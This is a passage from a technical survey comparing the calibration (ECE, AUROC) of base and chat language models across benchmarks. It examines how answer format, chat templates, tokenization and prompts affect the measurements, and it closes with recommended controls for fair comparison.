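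Outside evaluators face the same limit when a company releases only the finished model. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, measured the calibration of four OpenAI reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The models stated their confidence as a percentage.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 96.2% | 100% | 4% |
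| o4-mini (high) | 96.9% | 99% | 3% |
| o3 (high) | 96.7% | 84% | 24% |

The low calibration errors of o1 and o3-mini are weak evidence that these models are well calibrated, because a program that wrote "100%" after every answer would have equally low errors at this level of accuracy. The figures for o3 are more informative. Its average confidence was about 13 points below its accuracy, so it was underconfident on these easy problems, whereas OpenAI's diagram showed that GPT-4 was overconfident. Its calibration error was even larger than 13 points, which means that its confidence and accuracy differed by at least 24 points in at least one group of answers.

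## Tests of open base and chat models across subjects and tasks

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example of publishing calibration results for both the base and chat versions of a model. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none of them. Outside researchers can run their own tests on Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, because anyone can download both the base and chat weights. Their tests cover many more tasks than OpenAI's subset of MMLU, but only on models with up to 72 billion parameters.

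### Llama 2 and its contemporaries

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Calibration was generally worse after RLHF. The paper shows the base model's results only in a chart but gives figures for the chat model. Using the share of ten sampled answers that agreed as its confidence, the chat model had an ECE of 0.151 on TriviaQA, 0.266 on SciQ and 0.405 on TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude also had their lowest ECE on TriviaQA (0.07 to 0.14) and their highest on TruthfulQA (0.41 to 0.45).

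The base model may also be worse calibrated on difficult material, so these differences between datasets don't show that post-training harms calibration more there. Testing that requires comparing the calibration gap between the base and chat versions across datasets.

He, Cui and colleagues (*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, 2023) tested more pairs of base and chat models on more tasks. They compared the first Llama models with Vicuna, a chat model built on them, and Llama 2 with Llama-2-Chat, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They turned seven tasks into questions with lettered answers: MMLU, TruthfulQA, LogiQA, HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues), OpenbookQA (elementary science), CivilComments (judging whether an online comment is toxic) and IMDB (judging whether a film review is positive).

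Every chat model had a higher ECE than its base model when averaged over the tasks. In larger models, the difference in accuracy shrank or reversed, but the difference in calibration remained. On individual tasks, however, some base models were underconfident when the prompt had no solved examples, and their chat versions had a lower ECE. This advantage could disappear when the prompt included five examples.

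He and colleagues also measured how much post-training had sharpened Llama-2-Chat 70B's probabilities on each task by finding the temperature that brought them closest to the base model's. A temperature of 1 would mean no sharpening. The temperature was 1.25 on OpenbookQA, 1.29 on HellaSwag, 1.33 on IMDB, 2.27 on MMLU, 2.85 on LogiQA, 3.05 on TruthfulQA and 3.62 on CivilComments. IMDB and CivilComments both have two options. If the base model gives an option 70%, these temperatures imply that the chat model gives it about 76% on IMDB and 96% on CivilComments.

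Each temperature is estimated from only five questions, so the exact values are uncertain. But they vary enough to cast doubt on the idea that post-training sharpens probabilities equally everywhere, which Kadavath and colleagues' success with a single temperature on three evaluations had suggested. The sharpening also does not clearly increase with unfamiliarity. The largest temperature is for toxic comments, a subject that safety training probably covered directly.

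### Six newer pairs on MMLU

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six base models and their chat versions the same plain prompt:

| Model | Base ECE | Chat ECE | Base accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 74.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 81.4% | 82.1% |
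| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 73.0% | 74.4% |

ECE rose from the base to the chat model in every pair, by 0.131 on average, even though accuracy also rose. Adding the chat template raised ECE by a further 0.027. The base models had fairly similar ECE, but the increase ranged from 0.022 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.322 for Gemma 3 4B, so a base model's calibration is a poor predictor of how much calibration its chat version will lose. For example, the two Qwen3 base models were almost equally well calibrated, but the smaller one's chat version had twice the ECE of the larger one's.

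The paper describes these ECE values as covering all four options, but they look like values for the top answer alone. Gemma 3 4B has a reported Brier score of 0.381, but at 57% accuracy its score over all four options could not exceed about 0.32 if the probabilities add up to 1. If the ECE values cover only the top answer, they are not comparable with OpenAI's 0.007 and 0.074 for GPT-4, which cover every option. Most of the accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a sample of 285 questions, five for each MMLU subject. With so few questions, chance could explain the small change in Llama 3.1 70B, but it is unlikely to explain the changes in the Gemma models or Qwen3 4B.

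If the ECE covers top answers, we can estimate the average confidence of a chat model that is overconfident throughout by adding its ECE to its accuracy. This gives about 95% for Gemma 3 4B, 97% for Gemma 3 27B, and 94% and 93% for the two Qwen3 models. Within each of these families, the larger model was therefore better calibrated mainly because it was right more often, rather than because it was less confident. The Llama chat models were less confident, at about 81% and 87%.

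Models outside these six pairs change in the same direction. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) presents reliability diagrams on MMLU for open models that their developers tuned on different instruction datasets. The models become overconfident after tuning, whichever dataset was used.

### Free-form answers on easier and harder questions

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested chat models on short-answer questions. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and calculated it twice, once with the chat model that wrote the answer and once with its base model, given the same question and answer. Besides TriviaQA and MMLU, they used WebQuestions and Natural Questions, which contain questions that people typed into a search engine, and SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Their prompt didn't include the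 passages that the SQuAD questions are about, so many of those questions were probably very hard to answer.

Each cell gives ECE from the chat model's probabilities, then from the base model's:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.05 |
| TriviaQA | 0.17 / 0.03 | 0.34 / 0.11 | 0.21 / 0.03 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 / 0.19 | 0.45 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.16 |
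| Natural Questions | 0.45 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.32 | 0.44 / 0.23 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 0.32 | 0.45 / 0.21 |

The chat models' own probabilities were worse calibrated in all 15 cases. Both the chat and base models' probabilities were far worse calibrated on SQuAD than on TriviaQA. For Llama, ECE was 0.35 higher on SQuAD with the chat model's probabilities and 0.27 higher with the base model's. The gap between the two grew by 0.09, about a quarter of the chat model's increase. For Qwen and OLMo, it grew by 0.05, about a fifth. Post-training harmed calibration somewhat more on the harder questions, but most of the additional error also appeared with the base models' probabilities.

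Those scores do not show how well a base model judges its own answers. If it wrote the answers itself, it would usually pick tokens to which it assigns higher probability, so its confidence would be higher, and a different share of the answers would be right. Tan and colleagues made the direct comparison on TriviaQA, where each model scored its own answers. All three chat models were also worse calibrated than their base models on that test.

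Some of the base models' calibration error on the harder datasets may come from averaging token probabilities. Suppose a model gives "George" a probability of 50% as the start of its answer, then 99% each to "W." and "Bush". The probability of the full name is 49%, but the average over the three tokens is 83%. Once a model has begun a name, the rest is often easy to predict, so a wrong answer can have a high average. Measuring confidence as the share of repeated samples that agree in meaning avoids this problem, and Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on factual questions by that measure. The ECE of 0.30 on SQuAD is therefore weak evidence that Llama's base model is poorly calibrated.

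Most of the calibration gap between chat and base models remained at larger sizes. Among four Qwen2.5 chat models tested on TriviaQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.209 at 72 billion, while the matching base models' ECE fell from 0.112 to 0.044. The difference therefore shrank from 0.229 to 0.165.

A question can also be unfamiliar only in its wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested Llama 2 base and chat models on paraphrases of the same questions. A model that responds only to meaning should give the same distribution of answers for every paraphrase. Differences between paraphrases consistently accounted for a larger share of the total variation in answers for the chat model than for the base model. Combining answers over several paraphrases did little to improve the base model's calibration, which suggests that the model was already well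 calibrated on each one. The paper suggests that post-training may make a model overfit to particular phrasings.

### Languages with little training data

Huang and colleagues also tuned their three base models on instruction datasets in widely used languages, without any preference optimization, and tested them again on GlobalMMLU, where only the language changes. The table gives ECE before and after tuning on Alpaca, one of the three datasets they used:

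| Model | Average of 42 languages | Arabic | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 → 0.242 | 0.055 → 0.288 | 0.071 → 0.138 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 → 0.192 | 0.060 → 0.331 | 0.072 → 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 → 0.162 | 0.025 → 0.194 | 0.055 → 0.124 |

Tuning raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. Llama's average accuracy, for example, went from 43% to 44%. ECE rose less than average in Amharic for all three models, and more than average in Arabic. The increase therefore did not simply grow with unfamiliarity, or it would have been greatest in Amharic, where the base models did little better than guess.

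The same was true of Amharic with the other two datasets, OpenHermes and Tulu 3. After tuning on Tulu 3, calibration in Amharic improved slightly for both Mistral (ECE fell from 0.072 to 0.063) and Llama (from 0.055 to 0.047). These results are exceptions to Huang and colleagues' general conclusion that instruction tuning harms calibration in every language.

One likely reason is that tuning can only exaggerate a preference between the options that the base model already has. Suppose tuning raises the odds between options to the power 2.5. If the base model gives its top option 28% and the other three 24% each, the top option rises only to 33%. If the other three still share the rest equally, a top option at 50% rises to 84%, and one at 95% rises to almost 100%. The increase is 34 points in the 50% case and about 5 points in the other two, so the damage to calibration should be greatest where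 a model has partial knowledge. This fits the results for Llama, whose probabilities after tuning on Alpaca remained much more evenly spread in Amharic than in Arabic.

Results on the harder benchmark, MMLU-ProX, were similar. For every combination of model and tuning dataset, average ECE rose less there than on GlobalMMLU, and Mistral's fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 with OpenHermes and with Tulu 3. Llama's ECE was higher on MMLU-ProX than on GlobalMMLU both before and after tuning on OpenHermes, but tuning narrowed the gap, leaving ECE at 0.159 on MMLU-ProX and 0.071 on GlobalMMLU. Testing only the tuned model would have made tuning seem more harmful on MMLU-ProX.

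### Individual subjects and a specialist task

Breakdowns by subject seldom cover both the base and chat versions of a model. He et al. published expected calibration error (ECE) for all 57 MMLU subjects, but only for Llama-2-Chat 70B. Its ECE ranged from 0.05 in high school government and politics to 0.37 in moral scenarios, and was also high in virology (0.35), econometrics (0.34) and professional law (0.31).

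In each subject, they chose a temperature to match the chat model's probabilities to the base model's on five questions, which allows an indirect comparison of the two models. ECE then dropped to 0.06 in econometrics and 0.05 in professional law, which suggests that most of the error there came from post-training. In moral scenarios and virology it was still 0.18 and 0.17, so the base model may have been poorly calibrated there too. The smaller subjects have only about 100 questions, so these figures are noisy. In a bin of ten answers with a true accuracy of 50%, measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points through chance alone.

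Post-training sometimes improved calibration on a specialist task, sorting requests to a voice assistant. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, gave models 500 requests and asked them to write the matching label from a list of 60. Instruction tuning raised ECE for five of the eight models tested in both versions. It lowered ECE for the other three, from 0.220 to 0.085 for Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.396 to 0.329 for Llama 3.1 8B. But in Tan and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both became worse calibrated after post-training.

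The confidence measure may explain part of this reversal. Ganesh and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the entire generated text, which could run to 20 tokens, and gave the models no solved examples. A base model may write the right label and then keep writing, and every extra token lowers this probability. If the label has a probability of 90% and ten further tokens have 80% each, the measured confidence is about 10%. Instruction tuning could then reduce ECE just by teaching the model to stop after the label, even if the model got no better at judging which label is right.

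## How question and answer format change the comparison

The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on how likely it is to reply in the expected format and on which answer it favours when it does. Post-training changes both. A base model that tends to open with a full sentence assigns a low probability to a bare "B", even if it nearly always chooses B. Unless researchers separate these effects, they can mistake a difference in phrasing for a difference in calibration.

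### Answer uncertainty and format uncertainty

He and colleagues separate the two with a short formula. Let x be the question, y a response and F the form of that response, such as "starts with an option letter". Then

p(y|x) = p(y|x, F) × p(F|x).

The probability p(y|x) of a response y is in general a sum over all possible forms F, but each response has only one form, so only one term, p(y|x, F)p(F|x), is nonzero. He et al. call the uncertainty in p(y|x, F) "answer uncertainty" and the uncertainty in p(F|x) "format uncertainty".

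Suppose a base model is given the question about the US president in 2006, with George W. Bush as option B. It starts its reply with a letter 40% of the time, and otherwise with words such as "The answer is". When it starts with a letter, that letter is B 90% of the time. The probability of B as the next token is then 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. If the model's preferred option is right on 90% of such questions, the model looks underconfident by 54 percentage points, although its probabilities are perfectly calibrated when only the options are compared.

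He et al. found this pattern in Llama base models on MMLU, measuring each answer letter's probability over the whole vocabulary. Without solved examples, the letters together received little probability. With five solved examples to show the answer format, their combined probability rose and ECE fell sharply, especially in the larger models.

Writing the options as "(A)" has a similar effect. The prompt can then end with an opening bracket, so the model only has to predict the letter, and B in the example would get 90% directly. With this layout, solved examples changed the base models' ECE much less.

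Neither change helps chat models much, because they usually gave a letter immediately on these prompts. If a chat model starts with a letter 99% of the time and then picks B with 99% probability, B's overall probability is 98%. A better layout can raise only the probability of starting with a letter, and the overconfidence is in the choice of letter. Format also explains why a chat model had a lower ECE than its base model on some tasks when the prompt had no examples, since the base model's low confidence there came partly from the format.

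Another way to remove the format factor is to divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. In the example, 0.36 / 0.40 gives 90% again. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) measured confidence this way and found that brackets and examples had little effect on calibration, as the formula predicts. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.005 on MMLU without examples, 0.004 with five examples and 0.011 with bracketed letters.

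In recent models, the format factor is often close to 1. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) covers six open models, including Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini, on tasks with 20 answer options. The models put at least 99.9% of their probability on the option labels, yet their ECE ranged from 0.185 to 0.293. Almost all of that error must come from how they divide probability among the options.

He and colleagues showed that training can teach a format without damaging the answer part. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama base model to pick the lettered option that matched a word named in the question, which is a very simple task. In some runs they trained only the format, for example by using DPO to make the model prefer "(A)" over "It's (A)". In others they trained the choice of letter, alone or together with the format. They then tested every version on MMLU.

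The format-only versions stayed about as well calibrated as the base model with solved examples, and the DPO version also learned the task, improving from 70% to 96% correct. The versions trained on the choice of letter became overconfident on MMLU, even though the training task required none of the knowledge MMLU tests. Overconfidence learned on one easy task can therefore spread to unfamiliar subjects. This was a small experiment on one model, and He and colleagues do not know how to separate format from answers when training on ordinary conversations.

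### A space before the letter

Small details of the prompt can change the comparison even after normalization. Many tokenizers have one token for "B" and another for "B" with a space in front. If a prompt ends with "Answer:", researchers can add the space themselves and read the probability of the plain letter, or leave it out and read the token that includes the space. *Mind the Gap* reports both for all 14,042 MMLU test questions. Each cell gives the ECE of the base model, then of the chat model:

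| Model | Plain letter | Letter with space |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 / 0.042 | 0.005 / 0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.012 / 0.049 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.074 / 0.203 | 0.017 / 0.204 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.014 / 0.128 | 0.005 / 0.120 |

The chat model was worse calibrated than the base model in every cell, but the difference depended on the token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference doubled from 0.016 to 0.033, mostly because the base model improved.

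On five other benchmarks, the choice of token determined whether the base or chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had the higher ECE. When the researchers read the letter without a space, the chat version had a higher ECE than the base model on HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and two sets of school science questions, and a lower one on TruthfulQA. When they read the letter with its space, all five results reversed. None of the differences exceeded 0.020, so small gaps in ECE between a base model and its chat version are weak evidence in either direction.

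### "None of the above"

Solved examples do not fix every format problem. When a question lists four concrete options, a model only has to compare them. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether their base models could also judge each option independently by replacing the last one with "none of the above", which is the right answer whenever the replaced option was correct. The change makes some questions ambiguous, but they considered it sensible for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

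With "none of the above" as the last option, accuracy on MMLU dropped steeply and calibration on that option became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and neither five nor 20 solved examples corrected this. The required reply was still a single letter, so the error was probably in the answer part of the formula. This is a clear exception to the assumption by He and colleagues that a base model's choice between options is well calibrated once the format is settled.

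A bias against one option can add a lot to ECE. Suppose "none of the above" is right on 25% of questions but gets an average probability of 5%. The other three options together get 95% and are right 75% of the time, so their probabilities are about 6.7 points too high on average. ECE over all four options is then about ¼ × 0.20 + ¾ × 0.067 = 0.10, provided the errors do not cancel inside bins.

Later models have the same weakness. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports results for 28 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and the chat version of Qwen2.5 72B. Their average score on a set of MMLU questions was 0.738 in the ordinary format, 0.674 with "none of the above" as a wrong option and 0.350 with it as the right answer. These scores measure accuracy, but they suggest a serious calibration problem. A model that scored 0.350 while putting nearly all its probability on one option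 per question would be overconfident by about 65 points. The averages do not separate base models from their chat versions, so we can't tell whether post-training makes this bias stronger or weaker.

### First tokens and written answers

Chat models can also depart from the expected format by beginning with "Sure" or refusing to answer. Researchers can still read the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position, but the most likely letter may not be the answer the model goes on to write.

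Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a chat model's first-token choice differs from the answer it writes. They asked six chat models for a single letter and trained a classifier to identify the choice in each written reply. On MMLU, the two differed in 51% of cases for Llama 2 7B, 35% for the 13B version, 13% for the 70B version, and between 9% and 15% for three Mistral models. On survey questions about public issues, disagreement reached 66% for Llama 2 7B, partly because the model often refused to answer. It also refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject.

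Stricter instructions usually reduced the disagreement, but a sample answer could distort the first token. When the prompt illustrated the format with "Answer: C", C was Llama 2 70B's most likely first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt just asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly.

This mismatch can make a chat model seem less accurate than it is. In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma 7B's first-token choices were right on 30% of MMLU questions and its written answers on 51%. The model usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the letter came later. If its average confidence were the same under both methods, scoring the first token instead of the written answer would make the model look about 21 percentage points more overconfident. When the researchers reworded or reordered the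 questions, choices read from the letter's later position were slightly more stable than first-token choices, but less stable than written answers.

He et al. found that Llama 2 chat models usually start their replies with an answer letter, but they used a plain prompt ending in "Answer:", whereas the models Wang et al. tested had to open their own replies. Sanz-Guerrero et al. put "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn, which makes a greeting unlikely, so first-token mismatch probably explains little of the overconfidence they found.

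### The chat template's own effect

In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, the chat template raised ECE by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 13.1 for post-training itself. The template raised ECE in all six models, by between 0.2 points (Qwen3 4B) and 4.9 points (Llama 3.1 8B).

The relative effects of post-training and the template differed between model families, which the averages don't show. For Gemma 3 4B, post-training added 32.2 points and the template added 3.8. For Llama 3.1 8B, post-training added 5.1 points, about the same as the template. For Llama 3.1 70B, post-training added 2.2 points and the template added 2.9.

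The template's effect may be smaller than it appears from these figures, because the wording changed as well. The plain prompt introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the template version included an instruction to answer the question. He and colleagues also found that putting questions into a conversation format made little difference to accuracy or ECE when the prompt included five solved examples. Without examples, their chat models were underconfident when the options were labeled "A" and overconfident when they were labeled "(A)". One explanation for the underconfidence is that the models were less likely to open with a bare letter inside a conversation.

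The exact instruction may matter more than the template. *Mind the Gap* instructed chat models to answer strictly in the form "Answer: X", and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of about 0.04. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also used the template but gave no such instruction, and they measured an ECE of 0.167 for the same model on MMLU. Accuracy was close to 69% in both cases. The difference in ECE is several times the average effect of the template, but the comparison is rough because the later test used far fewer questions and may have calculated ECE differently.

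The template also marks whether the user or the assistant gave an answer, which affects a model's confidence when it judges a completed answer.

### The same answer after different prompts

Most tests that change the prompt also change the answers, which makes it hard to isolate the prompt's effect on confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. They asked five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, mostly without answer options. For each guess, they kept the stated probability and the grade, and recalculated token confidence after different prompts. Token confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so answers did not score lower just because they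 were long.

One prompt contained only the question, and another was the original request for a guess and a probability. Switching between them changed the gap in ECE between verbalized and token confidence by an average of 0.287, almost as much as the average gap with the bare question (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the switch changed which type of confidence was better calibrated.

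The average ECE of token confidence barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, but the errors were in opposite directions. After the bare question, token confidence averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the full request, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. The same model could therefore look underconfident or overconfident on the same answers, depending on which prompt preceded them.

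Token confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better after the full request than after the bare question. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, and it rose in every combination. A uniform change in confidence could not raise AUROC.

The split between answer and format offers an explanation. After a bare question, a chat model may start with a full sentence instead of a one-word answer, and the chance of this varies by question. Suppose we compare a right answer to one question with a wrong answer to another. On the first question, the model answers in one word 10% of the time, and when it does, it gives the right answer 90% of the time, so that answer's token probability is 9%. On the second, it answers in one word 40% of the time, and when it does, it gives the wrong answer 50% of the time, so that answer's token probability is 20% and it ranks above the right one. If the prompt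 asks for one word and the model always complies, the probabilities become 90% and 50%, and the right answer ranks higher.

Kim and Kang's further tests fit this explanation. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. With that instruction, changing the marker before the answer from "Answer:" to "Guess:" and asking for a probability each made almost no difference.

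The comparison unfairly favors the original request because the models generated their guesses in response to it, and a model tends to give a high probability to its own output. Kim and Kang therefore repeated the test with answers that the models had generated after the short-guess instruction alone. Token confidence again separated right answers from wrong ones much better after that instruction (AUROC 0.775) than after a bare question (0.573).

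The prompt mattered less when questions had lettered options, probably because both prompts then required a letter as the answer. Switching prompts changed the gap between verbalized and token confidence by less than 0.06 ECE for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5 9B it changed the gap by 0.148 on MMLU and 0.343 on SciQ.

The effect was weaker in base models, where the ECE gap moved by an average of 0.140 and AUROC rose in only 9 of the 20 combinations. But the base models often failed to write a guess and a probability in the requested form, so Kim and Kang could use only 12% of the questions for Ministral 3 8B and 16% for Llama 3 8B, compared with more than 90% for the two Qwen models. The questions they could use may be unusual, so this is only weak evidence that base models are less sensitive to the prompt.

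### Controls for a fair comparison

Overconfidence in chat models remains when researchers control for much of the effect of format. Müller and colleagues wrote four prompts with three solved examples each and looked for the one that put the most probability on the answer labels. They restricted replies to those labels and normalized the probabilities. Many chat models put nearly all their probability on a single option, both on MMLU and on harder reasoning questions. Mistral's models were an exception, although *Mind the Gap* found that the chat version of Mistral 7B was clearly worse calibrated than its base model.

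A comparison meant to isolate the effect of post-training on calibration needs several controls:

- Both models should answer the same questions with the same solved examples. A second run without examples shows how much each model depends on them.
- Researchers should report the total probability on the answer labels before normalizing. If a model gives the labels only 5%, its normalized confidence describes a kind of reply that it rarely produces. The *AnyJev Technical Report* uses 99% as its threshold.
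- The chat model should run with and without its template, with identical wording in both runs. Otherwise the template's effect includes the effect of the new instruction.
- The letter token should match the way the tokenizer would normally split the completed prompt, including any space.
- For chat models, researchers should check the most likely letter against the written answer, and count refusals separately.
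- For free-form questions, they should calculate token confidence after the prompt that produced the answer, and publish that prompt in full.
- Both models' results need confidence intervals from the same resampled questions, particularly when their ECE differs by only one or two points.

A developer who wants to use confidence scores in a product has to test them with the product's own prompt, including its template. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the answers were the same after the bare question and the full request. But a rule that sent every answer with a token confidence below 0.5 to a human reviewer would probably have flagged most answers after the bare question and far fewer after the full request.

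## Calibration error versus telling right answers from wrong

If a model gives its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones, a developer can send answers below a confidence threshold to a human reviewer. This can work even if every confidence is too high, because the developer can raise the threshold. ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a rise in ECE after post-training doesn't show that a model has become worse at telling them apart.

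In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) give the example of a model whose confidence is 0.9 in every right answer and 0.8 in every wrong one. If it gets 60% of the questions right, its ECE is 0.38, yet its AUROC is 1 because a threshold of 0.85 separates all the right answers from the wrong ones. Conversely, Tian and colleagues point out that a program that guesses at random on true/false questions and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because all its answers have the same confidence.

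### Sharper probabilities in the same order

Suppose a calibrated model answers three equally large groups of two-option questions, with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Post-training then multiplies the log-odds of each confidence p, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 2.5. A confidence of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 1.5 to the power 2.5, or about 2.76 to 1. The new confidence is 0.73.

| Confidence before (and share right) | Confidence after | Gap |
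|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.10 |

ECE rises from 0 to 0.14, the average of the three gaps. The groups stay in the same order, so AUROC remains 0.67. The Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.18 to 0.20. Dividing the logits by 2.5, the temperature that worked for Anthropic's RLHF model, restores the original confidences exactly.

When questions have more than two options, changing the temperature can change how they rank by the model's confidence. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 50%, 48%, 1% and 1%, and another has 46%, 18%, 18% and 18%. The model is slightly more confident on the first, but after the same sharpening, its top option has 53% on the first and 78% on the second, because the first question's top two options are almost equally probable. A small change in AUROC after post-training can therefore come from sharpening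 alone.

If sharpening gives every answer the same confidence of 1.0, AUROC is 0.5 and temperature scaling can't undo the sharpening, as *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) notes.

If a developer can use labeled answers to fit a correction, a confidence measure's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones matters more than its original ECE. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested several ways to measure confidence in models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. Corrections fitted on half the data gave nearly every method a low ECE on the other half, so the useful way to compare methods was by AUROC, which measures this ranking.

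### How well chat models rank their answers

Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (school science) and WinoGrande (working out whom or what a sentence refers to). They measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter that the model wrote. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated. More accurate models did tend to rank their answers better, with a correlation of 0.83 between average accuracy and average AUROC. Six of the 14 models show the range:

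| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about equally accurate but differed widely in AUROC, so accuracy is only a rough guide to AUROC. AUROC also varied by task, averaging 0.579 on WinoGrande and between 0.666 and 0.719 on the other four sets, although accuracy on WinoGrande was not unusually low. Plaut and colleagues suspect that WinoGrande's deliberately tricky sentences lowered the AUROC.

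The probabilities were also used to decide when a model should decline to answer. A right answer was worth 1 point, a wrong answer −2, and declining 0. A threshold chosen on just 20 labeled questions raised Llama 3 8B's score from −24.3 to 10.3 points per 100 questions, and Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's information about its uncertainty but does not erase it. Their results show that useful information remains in most chat models. But they tested no base models, so a chat model's AUROC of 0.7 could be much lower than its base model's or no lower.

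### Base and chat versions compared

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested both versions of Llama 3 8B on 5,000 TriviaQA questions, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the measure of confidence.

| | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 47.8% | 58.4% |
| AUROC | 0.847 | 0.833 |
| Accuracy on the more confident half | 74.0% | 82.8% |

AUROC barely changed. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy by 26.3 points for the base model and 24.4 for the chat model. Perfect ranking would have raised it by 47.8 points for the base model, to 95.6%, and by 41.6 for the chat model. The base model therefore achieved 55% of its possible gain, and the chat model 59%.

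The difference of 0.014 in AUROC is also smaller than the change that grading errors could plausibly cause. An earlier version of Cacioli's automatic grader often marked right answers wrong when they appeared inside a longer sentence. Correcting this lowered the AUROC of Mistral 7B's chat version from 0.855 to 0.792.

Subjects differ more than the averages suggest. Cacioli also calculated the fraction of uncertainty about whether an answer is right that is removed by knowing the model's confidence. For questions on science and technology, this fraction fell from 0.256 in the base model to 0.140 in the chat model. For sports it rose from 0.269 to 0.350, and for popular culture from 0.331 to 0.345. On a second dataset, Natural Questions, the chat model's confidence was slightly more informative overall than the base model's. This is only one pair of models, but the results suggest that post-training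 can make confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong in one subject and more useful in another.

In an older comparison that is less favorable to chat models, Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened Llama 2 70B's selective accuracy. They measured this as the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. That area depends on overall accuracy as well as on how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so the result doesn't show how much RLHF changed the ranking.

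AUROC also depends on how researchers calculate confidence. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), the Mistral 7B base model had an AUROC of 0.67 on TriviaQA when confidence was averaged over the answer's tokens and 0.80 when it was taken from the least likely token. Kim and Kang found a similarly large change when they altered only the prompt before a fixed answer. Both changes are much larger than the difference in AUROC between Cacioli's two Llama models.

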